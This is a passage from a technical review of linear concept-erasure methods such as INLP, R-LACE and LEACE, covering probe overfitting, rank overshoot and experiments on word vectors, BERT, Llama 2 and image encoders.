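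The auditor can also test directly whether the class means of the erased fresh data are equal, without training a classifier. Ramdas and colleagues find that the power of the accuracy test grows at the best possible rate but may be worse by a constant factor. Their formula for the best possible test gives about 13,000 examples as enough in the last row, instead of 24,000. A direct test cannot replace the probe because it does not show how accurately an attacker could predict the attribute, but it is a useful addition.

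### Do probes generalise to new samples?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, re-examined Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They suspected that the probes had learned chance patterns in one collection of tweets. They repeated the adversarial training, then tested the probes on 10,000 held-out tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data, and on other tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

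| Test data | Gender, no adversarial training | Gender, after adversarial training | Age, no adversarial training | Age, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| New Twitter sample of 100 authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage was specific to the original sample and would not bias decisions about new people. Their strongest evidence comes from outside the original collection, where most scores were close to 50% even without adversarial training. Within the collection, the probes still beat chance on unseen authors by a statistically significant margin. These scores are lower than the 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age that Elazar and Goldberg reported, but Barrett and colleagues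 also trained on 12,000 fewer tweets, so keeping the training and test authors separate may not explain the whole drop.

The sample of 100 authors shows why confidence intervals should be computed by person. If its 49,600 tweets were independent, a score of 52.6% would be 11 standard errors above chance. But with so few people the tweets are far from independent, and Barrett and colleagues do not mark the score as significant.

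A more basic limit on what these results can show about erasure is that Barrett and colleagues trained every probe on the original collection before testing it on the other data sets. A probe that fails on hotel reviews may have learned a direction that does not carry gender there, while another direction does. Only a new probe trained on vectors of hotel reviews could find that other direction. Barrett and colleagues also did not revisit race, for which Elazar and Goldberg reported 59.7% on unseen tweets.

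The right test depends on how someone might use the vectors. If a company trains a hiring model once and applies it unchanged to new applicants, the model may carry over a link it learned from the old sample, so testing an already trained probe on new data is a reasonable check. If the company releases the erased vectors, a recipient who knows the gender of some of the people can train a new classifier, so the right check is to train a new probe.

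## Why does INLP remove more directions than the concept needs?

For a binary attribute, linear guardedness requires deleting only one direction, the difference between the class means. INLP often deletes dozens, and sometimes hundreds. The number of directions deleted beyond the minimum needed is called rank overshoot. Deleting extra directions can also remove unrelated information.

INLP removes extra directions for two reasons. First, even with unlimited data, the best classifier usually doesn't point along the difference between the class means, because it gives more weight to directions in which the vectors vary little. Removing its direction therefore leaves part of that difference, which takes more rounds to remove. Second, sampling noise adds further rounds, because a classifier with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data.

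### A good classifier can be a poor guide to what to delete

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes in two dimensions have means that differ by δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The class means are therefore 2 standard deviations apart on the first coordinate and 20 apart on the second.

When both classes have the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier has weights w = C⁻¹δ. Here, dividing each coordinate's gap by its variance gives (2, 200). The classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and is almost never wrong.

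INLP deletes that direction. The remaining direction is very nearly the first coordinate, on which the classes are still 1.98 standard deviations apart, so a new classifier is right Φ(0.99) = 84% of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only direction left. The mean gap (1, 1) is 44 degrees from the direction INLP deleted first. Deleting the mean gap instead would have brought every linear classifier to chance in one step.

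One round is enough only if C⁻¹δ points the same way as δ, as it does when the variance is equal in all directions. In general, the weights of the k-th predictor lie in the space spanned by C⁻¹δ, C⁻²δ, …, C⁻ᵏδ, and INLP equalises the class means only once that space contains δ. This takes as many rounds as there are distinct variances among the principal axes of C along which the class means differ.

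For example, with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a gap of (2, 2, 2) between the means, the best accuracy is 99.9% after one round, 81% after two and 50% after three. In real vectors the variances are practically all different, so INLP would have to delete the whole space to make the means exactly equal. Users stop much earlier, when accuracy is close enough to chance, so the number of directions removed depends heavily on what they count as close enough.

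In Proposition 4.1 of the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, for squared loss, INLP does not find the smallest set of directions to delete. If X is the matrix of vectors and y contains the labels, R-LACE deletes the covariance direction Xᵀy in this case. INLP's first predictor is the least-squares solution, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally points in a different direction.

By their Proposition 4.2, INLP is optimal when the objective is a Rayleigh quotient, θᵀAθ/θᵀθ for a symmetric matrix A. The best direction is then the top eigenvector of A. Once INLP removes it, the next eigenvector becomes the best, so k rounds remove the k best directions.

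Partial least squares, which finds the direction with the greatest covariance with the labels, is one such objective. For a single label, its matrix A has only one non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector Xᵀy, so one round is enough. The small spread that misled the classifier in the two-dimensional example does not increase a direction's covariance with the labels.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains that SVMs miss the gap between the class means for a slightly different reason. An SVM maximizes the empty margin between the classes. If the classes are separable, its direction depends only on the points at their outer edges, not on how the points inside are distributed. Deleting that direction guarantees that the next linear classifier makes at least one mistake, but it may make very few.

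Regularisation can reduce the problem. A very strong penalty on the size of the weights keeps logistic regression close to w = 0, where the gradient points along the mean difference, so the learned weights point in almost the same direction. INLP would need fewer rounds with such a predictor.

### Sampling noise adds more rounds

Suppose every coordinate has a true variance of 1, so that one round would be enough with unlimited data. In a finite sample, the variances along the sample's own principal axes differ. With 768 coordinates and 1,000 examples, they range from about 0.015 to 3.5. A predictor trained on the sample puts more weight on the axes with little spread, so its direction does not line up with the mean gap, as in the two-dimensional example.

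For least-squares predictors, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the spread of sample variances, gives the size of the effect. Let γ = d/n be the number of coordinates divided by the number of fitting examples, with γ below 1, and let D be the true distance between the class means. The predictor in round r then has an accuracy on its own fitting data of about

Φ( ½ √( (D² + 4γ) γʳ⁻¹ / (1 − γʳ) ) )

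The table gives the result for 768 coordinates.

| Round | 1,000 examples, no attribute | 1,000 examples, D = 4 | 10,000 examples, no attribute | 10,000 examples, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 100% | 61.3% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 99.9% | 53.1% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 93.4% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 75.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 52.9% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the "no attribute" columns the labels are random, so there is nothing to remove. A user who removes directions until accuracy on the fitting data falls below 51% would still delete 27 directions with 1,000 examples and two with 10,000.

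A user can identify the cause by scoring each round's predictor on development data. A late predictor that beats chance only on the fitting data is fitting noise, while one that beats chance on both sets has found a real difference that earlier rounds missed. In the two-dimensional example, the second predictor would score 84% on either set. This check can explain the extra rounds, but it is a transferred probe, so it cannot show that the finished eraser works.

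Refitting INLP on more examples reduces the number of extra directions it removes because of noise, but not the number it removes because of unequal variances. Running INLP on shuffled labels shows how many rounds it would run on noise alone.

Ravfogel has pointed out that INLP needs to remove many directions even on its training set, so poor generalisation alone does not explain the extra rounds. But unequal variances and sampling noise both produce extra rounds on the training set, so this observation does not show which is responsible.

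### How many directions INLP and R-LACE need

In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. The task was to tell male-biased from female-biased words, with 7,350 words for training, 3,150 for development and 4,500 for testing. They tried every rank from 1 to 20 and ran each method five times. R-LACE brought a linear classifier's accuracy close to 50% at every rank, including rank 1, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20 directions.

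Noise explains little of this difference. Here γ is about 0.04, and even for classes six standard deviations apart, the formula above gives INLP's fourth predictor an accuracy of 51%. Unequal variances are therefore more likely to be the main cause.

The way the researchers labelled the words supports this explanation. They ranked words by their position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", so that direction separates the classes. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten such directions, defined by pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and a linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP lowered this to 54.4%. Deleting the direction that defines the labels doesn't equalise the class means, because other coordinates correlate with it.

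The R-LACE paper also compares the methods on biographies, using vectors from a frozen BERT model, reduced to 300 dimensions. It measures how well classifiers can predict a person's gender and profession from the vectors after erasure. Chance accuracy for gender was 53.52%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| R-LACE, rank 1 | 52.48% | 78.86% |
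| R-LACE, rank 100 | 52.77% | 77.28% |
| INLP, rank 1 | 98.98% | 79.09% |
| INLP, rank 100 | 53.21% | 71.94% |

INLP had to remove about 100 directions to erase the gender information that R-LACE erased by removing one. This lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for R-LACE. R-LACE lost only 1.9 points at rank 100, so the number of directions removed does not fully explain INLP's larger loss. INLP's directions all predict gender to some degree, and in biographies, features that predict gender often predict profession too.

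The damage also depends on the vectors INLP is applied to. On vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, 100 rounds lowered profession accuracy only from 85.12% to 84.98%.

R-LACE's rank-1 scores may slightly overstate how much gender information it removed if they come from transferred probes. A fresh probe with unlimited data might reach about 58% accuracy on the GloVe vectors and 52% on a balanced version of the biographies, by the Gaussian formula for the residual mean gap. This would weaken the claim that R-LACE removed gender completely, but erasing one R-LACE direction would still have removed far more gender information than erasing one INLP direction.

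The same contrast appears in an informal experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A linear classifier using vectors from the middle of the network distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy. After the experimenter deleted the classifier's direction, a new classifier still reached 90%. Deleting a single R-LACE direction instead reduced accuracy to about 50%.

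The two directions were about 53 degrees apart. The classifier's direction separated the classes cleanly, whereas R-LACE's direction had a large difference between them, like w and δ in the two-dimensional example. The pattern was the same for political left versus right. Regularising the classifier did not change this, although only a very strong penalty would be expected to.

### Late rounds behave much like random deletions

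Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the original INLP experiments on GloVe to examine what INLP's later rounds do to word vectors. They compared INLP with mean projection, which directly removes the difference between class means. With two classes, mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6% in one step, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

INLP's extra rounds changed the vectors much more than mean projection did. The researchers listed the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words before and after erasure. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43.

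INLP's changes seemed partly beneficial. On SimLex-999, which tests how well distances between word vectors match human judgements of similarity, INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, whereas mean projection raised it only to 0.385. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that the vectors contain a gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. If so, the late rounds might be removing subtle traces of gender that a single projection misses.

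But most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore replaced the later rounds with deletions of randomly chosen directions, favouring those in which the data vary most. They repeated each combination 500 times.

| Procedure | SimLex-999 correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.373 | – |
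| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 | – |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random deletions | 0.486 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random deletions | 0.478 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 35 random deletions | 0.447 | 0.43–0.46 |

Deleting random directions after round 8 worked as well as running more rounds of INLP. Without any targeted erasure, deleting random directions still produced nearly two thirds of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore comes from reducing the number of dimensions rather than from removing gender.

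The researchers found a similar pattern with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether, for example, male names lie closer to career words and female names to family words. After eight rounds of INLP, deleting random directions mostly lowered the scores, as further INLP rounds did. Deleting random directions from the start slightly raised the scores in most cases, so the drop generally required some targeted erasure first. The WEAT results are less reliable than those from SimLex-999 because each test uses only a handful of words and the scores fluctuated between rounds.

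Neither test measures how well a classifier can predict gender. Three-class accuracy fell from 39.9% after six rounds to 34.9% after twelve, with chance at 33.3%, so the late rounds may still have removed a weak but real gender signal. The experiment shows that late rounds have side effects similar to those of random deletion, but it doesn't show whether the late predictors were fitting noise.

### The number of rounds does not measure the size of a concept

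Researchers have often treated the number of directions INLP removes as a property of the model. The INLP paper concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace in GloVe. The R-LACE paper overturned that conclusion by finding a single direction that seemed to be enough.

The older reading still appears in current work. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) run INLP on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B until a classifier is barely better than chance at telling prompts that give the model a persona, such as always using emoji, from prompts that don't. They treat the space spanned by the deleted directions as the model's representation of the persona, and suggest that Llama responds more gradually than Qwen to changes in this space because Llama's has a smaller rank.

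Scaling this space up or down changes the models' behaviour, generally by more than adding a single persona direction does. This is good evidence that the space contains something relevant to the persona, but not that the persona depends on all of it. Each space was extracted from 350 maths problems, whereas Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, the first linear predictor could separate the prompts even if they were labelled at random.

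Jin and colleagues prove that the number of directions INLP removes can change even when the concept does not. Let *S* and *N* be independent standard normal variables, let the label be the sign of *S*, and let the vector be (*S* + *aN*, *N*). Changing *a* loses no information, because anyone who knows *a* can recover *S* and *N* from the vector.

With a = 0, the first predictor uses only the first coordinate, and deleting it removes the concept completely. With a = 1, the predictor subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly. Deleting that direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, S + 2N, from which a classifier can still guess the label correctly about 65% of the time, so INLP needs a second round. Deleting the first coordinate alone would have been enough, because that leaves only N, which is independent of the label.

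This proof assumes unlimited data, so its result isn't caused by noise. Jin and colleagues also tested a related iterative eraser on large finite samples. It stopped after one update in all 20 runs without this mixing, but made at least two updates in all 20 runs with each of five values of a between 0.5 and 2.

### What overshoot does to causal claims

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed using INLP to find out what information a model relies on. The method removes a property, such as each word's part of speech, from BERT's vectors and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. A large drop in accuracy is meant to show that the model was using the property. But if INLP also removes unrelated information, the drop may come from that loss instead.

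Elazar and colleagues therefore added a control that deletes the same number of directions at random. If random deletion does less harm than INLP, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for the task. Otherwise, they conclude there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

INLP often removes a very large number of directions because a predictor for k classes has k sets of weights, and INLP deletes all of them in each round. Guarding k classes never requires removing more than k − 1 directions. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors to remove grammatical relations between words, which had 41 classes. They stopped when a predictor was within one percentage point of chance on a development set, so the predictors in earlier rounds still used patterns that held for new words. This suggests that noise was not the main reason INLP removed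 more directions than necessary.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments. The table compares word-prediction accuracy in the two studies. Accuracy before any erasure was 94.12%.

| Property | Study | Directions deleted | After INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | Elazar and colleagues | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
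| | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | Elazar and colleagues | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | Elazar and colleagues | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |

In the rerun, random deletion did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so under this control the results were no longer evidence that BERT uses them. The change is clearest for fine part of speech, where INLP took more rounds and deleted 180 more directions than in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the different counts largely to chance factors such as the predictor's starting weights, which means a conclusion about BERT depended on how many rounds INLP happened to take.

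Some of the counts exceed the 768 coordinates available because the weights within a round overlap. In the rerun, deleting 779 directions lowered the rank of the test data from 739 to 110. So little of the original vectors remains that word prediction collapses whichever directions are deleted, so a comparison with random deletions can show almost no difference. Erasing grammatical relations by mean projection took only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79.49%, compared with 93.98% after 41 random deletions.

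Removing extra directions does less harm when they make up a small part of the space. Elazar and colleagues deleted 36 directions to remove information about whether a word starts a phrase, a two-class property for which one direction would have been enough. Word-prediction accuracy stayed at about 94%, as it did after they deleted random directions.

A second control in *Amnesic Probing* tests whether INLP removed too much. It gives the model the correct label for each word, retrains the final layer and checks whether word prediction recovers. Word prediction recovered fully for coarse part of speech but reached only 73.78% for grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of directions they removed.

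The random control can also make an unimportant property look important, because it matches the number of directions INLP deletes but not what those directions contain. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study concepts that correlate with the model's main task. They assume that some features depend only on the concept and others only on the task, and that the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. They prove that a classifier trained to maximise its margin will still use the task features if these widen the margin by helping to separate the examples nearest the boundary.

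INLP then deletes a direction that mixes concept and task. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that predicts profession and ignores gender. After one INLP projection, two people with the same profession but different genders can fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary, which makes it unfair. Its accuracy also drops, so someone using amnesic probing could wrongly conclude that it had relied on gender. The control, which removes random directions, would not correct this mistake because random directions have no particular tendency to contain task features.

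In experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the task features as the correlation between concept and task grew, until the main classifier did no better than guessing. Such losses can occur even without overshoot. If profession predicts gender, an eraser cannot equalise the class means without removing some information about profession. However, that unavoidable loss seems to have been small in the biographies experiment with frozen BERT, since R-LACE lowered profession accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points at rank 1.

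Deleting too few directions can have the opposite effect, making a model seem to use a concept less than it does. In the GPT-2 experiment, deleting the classifier's single direction barely changed GPT-2's output, which could suggest that it makes little use of gender. Deleting the R-LACE direction changed the output much more, and the model sometimes produced "she" where "he" fitted better.

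## How can R-LACE seem to have won before it has?

R-LACE can bring linear classifiers close to chance by deleting a single direction, but only if its training finds the right one. Training alternates between a predictor, which learns to predict the attribute, and an eraser, which learns to prevent this. When the predictor's accuracy falls to chance, the attribute may be gone, or the eraser may have changed and the predictor may not have adapted yet.

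The R-LACE objective scores a projection by the loss of the best possible predictor on the erased vectors. During training, the user sees only the loss of the current predictor, which was trained partly on earlier projections. The best predictor's loss can't be higher than the current one's, but it can be much lower. A low current loss therefore proves that the attribute is still readable in the fitting data, but a high loss doesn't show that the attribute is gone until the predictor has adapted to the current projection.

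### The eraser can overshoot the right answer

Suppose two equally common classes have identity covariance in two dimensions, and their means differ by δ = (2, 2). Deleting the direction of this difference, at 45° to the first axis, would reduce every linear classifier to chance accuracy. R-LACE instead starts by deleting the second coordinate, at 90°. The predictor learns to use the first coordinate and is correct Φ(1) = 84% of the time.

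The eraser now raises this predictor's loss while the predictor's weights stay fixed. If the weights are small, the loss depends almost entirely on the difference between the two classes' average scores. Turning the deleted direction from 90° to 45° shrinks that difference to zero.

That is the right answer, but the eraser keeps turning the deleted direction, because this puts the average scores in the wrong order and raises the loss even more. The loss peaks at 22.5°, halfway between the mean gap and the predictor's weights. The predictor is then right only 29% of the time, but retraining would reverse the sign of its weights and make it right 71% of the time.

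After the predictor retrains, the eraser turns back and overshoots 45° from the other side. The table shows this process when each one optimises fully before the other moves.

| Eraser phase | Direction deleted | Accuracy before the predictor retrains | Accuracy after it retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5° | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 79° | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | 17° | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 76° | 23% | 77% |
| Eventually | 15° and 75° in turn | 24% | 76% |

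The eraser never settles on 45°, and a retrained predictor always does well. But the two accuracies in each row average 50%, so averaging over both phases in a training log would make the attribute look erased. A single reading could also give that impression, because the predictor's weight on the remaining direction has to pass through zero to change sign. At zero, every vector gets the same score and accuracy is exactly at chance.

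R-LACE takes only a few gradient steps in each phase. If the steps are small enough, the swings in this example shrink until the eraser settles at 45°. Larger steps can keep the swings going, and so can the noise from computing each step on a small random batch of data.

Retraining the predictor after every small turn of the eraser would also prevent the overshoot, because any turn past 45° would let the retrained predictor do better. Pont and Garth's own editing method does this, refitting its probes at each iteration before changing the vectors again. They show that R-LACE's objective amounts to minimising how much a fully refitted predictor improves on the best constant guess.

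### Why the order of the game matters

Ravfogel and colleagues originally wrote the R-LACE game with the predictor choosing first. They believed the game was convex–concave, with a loss convex in the predictor's weights and concave in the projection, which would make the order irrelevant. But the loss is convex in the projection too, so the order matters, and their corrected version has the eraser choose first.

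If the predictor had to choose first, it would do best to set all its weights to zero. The eraser could respond to any other weights by deleting the halfway direction, as in the example, which makes the loss at least as high as that of the best constant guess. With zero weights, however, every projection gives the same loss, even one that leaves the attribute intact. A predictor at chance would therefore solve this version of the game regardless of what the eraser had deleted. When the eraser chooses first, the projection must work against the best predictor that anyone could train afterwards.

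### Freezing the projection and retraining the predictor

Ravfogel and colleagues saw signs of this rotation in their experiments: the objective "does not converge smoothly". They note that alternating updates are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium, even in a convex–concave game. So during training they repeatedly froze the projection, trained a predictor to convergence, and scored that predictor on the development set.

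In every experiment in "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure", this test eventually identified a projection that reduced the predictor to chance accuracy. Training then stopped with that projection as the final result. Because this simple procedure worked, the paper doesn't explore more complex algorithms with convergence guarantees.

The selected projection may be one that training only passed through, like 45° in the example. This doesn't matter for erasure, because the user deploys a fixed matrix and only needs it to work, even if further training would have changed it. But selecting it by its development score introduces a selection bias.

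For a binary attribute, the gap between the class means in the erased fitting data also shows whether the game is finished, and measuring it doesn't require training a predictor. In the example, the gap is 2.83 before erasure and still 1.08 after the eraser deletes the direction at 22.5°.

Retraining also tests only the type of predictor that the user retrains. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended the game to kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries by using a function, the kernel, to measure similarity between vectors. The resulting eraser hid gender from classifiers with the kernel used in training, but classifiers with other kernels could recover it because they could use patterns that the training predictor could not represent, however long it trained.

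### What rounding changes

Until the final rounding, R-LACE's relaxed matrix can shrink a direction instead of deleting it, which can make a predictor look weaker than it is. If the eigenvalue for a direction is 0.95 instead of 1, the matrix shrinks that direction to 5% of its length, and a linear predictor can recover the signal by making its weight 20 times larger. Learning this weight by gradient descent takes about 400 times as many steps at the same step size, because the target is 20 times further away and the gradient is 20 times smaller. If training stops early, the predictor's accuracy may therefore be near chance even though the information is still there.

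Rounding cannot weaken the erasure against a fully trained linear predictor with no limit on its weights. The relaxed matrix may shrink the directions that rounding keeps, but it does not remove them, so a linear map can turn the relaxed vectors into the rounded ones. Any linear predictor that works on the rounded vectors therefore has an equivalent on the relaxed vectors.

But a predictor with limited weights or too few training steps can predict the concept more accurately after rounding. If R-LACE must delete one direction and the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, rounding deletes the first direction and restores the second to full length. Users should therefore test the rounded projection, which is the one they will apply.

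When Ravfogel and colleagues deleted six directions from GloVe vectors, they checked how close the relaxed matrix was to a true projection. After training, its six largest eigenvalues were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0, so rounding changed little. This shows that the relaxed matrix was nearly a projection, but not that it deleted the right directions. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix is an exact projection throughout and still deletes the wrong direction.

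### What remains after perfect optimisation

Solving the game exactly would not remove the sampling error in the estimated mean difference. In the earlier Gaussian example, with 10,000 fitting examples, 768 dimensions and D = 4, the best linear classifier still gets 60.8% of new cases right.

Raising k, the number of directions to delete, might seem likely to make this worse, because more freedom to fit a sample usually means more overfitting. A projection that deletes k of d directions has k(d − k) adjustable numbers. In 768 dimensions, that is 767 for k = 1 and 66,800 for k = 100.

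At the exact solution, however, extra directions can only shorten the remaining mean gap, as they do for INLP once it has equalised the sample means. If the other 99 directions were random, the best linear accuracy on new data would fall slightly, from 60.8% to 60.1%.

Those extra directions depend on the starting matrix and the path of training, because the game doesn't determine them. Once the sample means are equal, the loss has reached its maximum, and every projection that removes the sample mean difference does equally well. Removing the extra directions may therefore discard useful information without making the attribute much harder to read.

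Real runs only get close to the solution, so this argument doesn't rule out harm from a high k. The extra freedom might let the eraser hide the attribute from predictors trained on the sample while leaving more of the true mean gap in place. Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

The R-LACE paper shows no sign of this problem. On vectors from a fine-tuned BERT model, a classifier identified gender with 54.59% accuracy after R-LACE deleted one direction and 54.33% after it deleted 100, with chance at 53.52%. The difference between the two scores is smaller than the variation between runs. But if these scores come from transferred probes, a fresh probe could find a difference that they missed.

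*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports less favourable results from a separate comparison. It scores methods on completeness, or how thoroughly they change a model's representation of a property. R-LACE scored 0.30 out of 1 when deleting 33 directions, and INLP scored 0.33 when deleting eight. R-LACE's completeness was also "noisy" at high ranks, which could come from training that had not settled or from extra directions that varied between runs. A low completeness score does not necessarily indicate overfitting, because information that only a nonlinear probe can detect would also lower it.

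Some evidence suggests that real R-LACE runs fit their sample closely enough to leave a trace in it. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, found that cross-validation on data erased with INLP gave below-chance accuracy, which occurs when an eraser cancels the class difference in a sample. Tentative experiments with R-LACE showed similar tendencies, but Johansson did not study the method thoroughly because it takes more computation. Below-chance accuracy is not itself evidence of leakage, though.

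### Why adversarial training of BERT is a different case

The much larger failure in the R-LACE paper is that of the adversarially trained BERT, a baseline that changes the whole encoder. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from biographies while a second classifier tried to predict gender from BERT's vectors. They reversed the gradient from the gender classifier, so that each update to BERT made gender harder for that classifier to predict. They tested both a linear gender classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units.

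By the end of training, the gender classifiers were always below 55% accuracy, but new ones did far better.

| BERT model | Accuracy of a new gender classifier |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on professions only | 96.89% |
| Also trained against a neural network | 99.57% |
| Also trained against a linear classifier | 99.23% |
| Fine-tuned on professions only, then R-LACE with one direction deleted | 54.59% |

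Gender was slightly easier to detect after adversarial training than after ordinary fine-tuning. In a footnote, Ravfogel and colleagues compare this with the smaller leaks that Elazar and Goldberg found.

The comparison changes both the classifier and the data, so this result is not necessarily overfitting. Elazar and Goldberg's check within their training data suggested that the cause was the opposing classifier rather than the sample, and the same explanation is likely for BERT. Its training used 70,000 batches of ten biographies, fewer than three passes through the 255,710 training examples, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual biographies.

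An encoder can also lower a classifier's accuracy by moving information, which R-LACE cannot do. A linear classifier uses only one direction of BERT's 768-dimensional output, so BERT can encode gender in another direction, and move it again when the classifier adapts. R-LACE works on fixed vectors and can only choose which directions to delete, so everything outside those directions stays the same.

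The BERT result is therefore a reason not to judge erasure by the classifier used in training, but it isn't evidence that R-LACE's projection overfits. In the same experiment, new classifiers scored close to chance after R-LACE, which rules out a failure as large as that of the adversarially trained encoders but not a leak of one or two percentage points from sampling error.

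## What do the reported cases show?

Identifying overfitting requires a linear probe's score on the fitting data and a fresh linear probe's score on new data, but few published experiments report both. The clearest examples come from LEACE and mean projection, and such measurements are scarce for INLP and R-LACE. Papers on these two methods usually report a single score on test data, and the reader has to work out the likely cause of that score.

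### Pleasant scenarios in Llama 2

An informal experiment from 2023 used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model whose internal vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. For each pair, the experimenters subtracted one scenario's vector from the other's and labeled the difference according to which scenario was more pleasant. Before erasure, logistic regression identified the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time.

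The experimenters split about 13,700 training pairs in half. They fitted each eraser on one half, trained a new linear probe on the other half and tested the probe on about 4,800 further pairs. The probe still scored above 50% after LEACE or mean projection, but it scored about 50% when they trained it on the same half as the eraser. They concluded that the erasers had overfitted, which is the natural reading of the two results.

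A large leak would not be surprising with so few examples per coordinate. If the true class means are two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to 84% accuracy before erasure, the Gaussian formula for the residual gap gives a best linear accuracy of 73% on new data. A probe trained on the other 6,850 pairs would reach about 65%. These estimates are rough because the real vectors do not have equal variance in every direction.

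The experimenters also scored the fresh probe on its own training half, as an upper bound on what a classifier could recover. That score cannot show a leak, because with 4,096 coordinates a weakly regularised probe could get close to 100% on the 6,850 pairs it was trained on, even after perfect erasure. Only accuracy on the test pairs is informative. There are 4,800 of them, so any accuracy above about 51.2% is significant at the 5% level.

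The same experiment included a test close to a single round of INLP. The experimenters deleted the direction of a logistic regression classifier, and a new probe then did as well as a probe trained without erasure. This is underfitting, since the deleted direction captured little of the difference between the class means.

### Faces

He and colleagues ran a much larger test of LEACE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "blond hair". Four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) each turned the photographs into vectors of 768 numbers. The test used 85 pairs of attributes, each with one to erase and one that a recipient of the vectors is allowed to predict.

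The main experiment used 161,840 images of 8,142 people. The researchers fitted each eraser on about 93,000 of these images and trained each attacker on about 23,000 images of other people.

| Probe after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In-sample linear probe | exactly 0.5 in every pair, fold and encoder |
| Fresh linear probe | 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder |
| Fresh neural network | 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the encoder |

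The difference between the first two rows is evidence of overfitting, and its size is about what sampling error would produce. By the Gaussian formula, a fresh linear probe with 23,000 training images should have an AUROC of about 0.52 for a balanced attribute and 0.55 for one that appears in 5% of images. The measured averages are at the upper end of this range, which makes sense because each person appears in about 20 images, so the sample contains less independent information than 23,000 images of different people would.

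The neural network's result has a different cause, which is that LEACE does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. The network's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than six times as much as the linear probe's. Fitting the eraser on more photographs could remove most of the information that the linear probe recovers, but it would barely affect an attacker using a small neural network.

### Chest X-rays

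The second data set is the one with chest tubes, where the permitted task is to detect a collapsed lung. The main encoder, RAD-DINO, was trained on chest X-rays and also outputs 768 numbers. Each eraser was fitted on about 11,000 images, roughly 800 of which showed a tube. The in-sample linear probe again had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but a fresh linear probe that was also given the diagnosis reached 0.606 among patients with the same diagnosis.

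To see how much of that leak came from sampling error, He and colleagues used the refitting test described earlier. The new fitting data included the images to be scored but not the attacker's training images.

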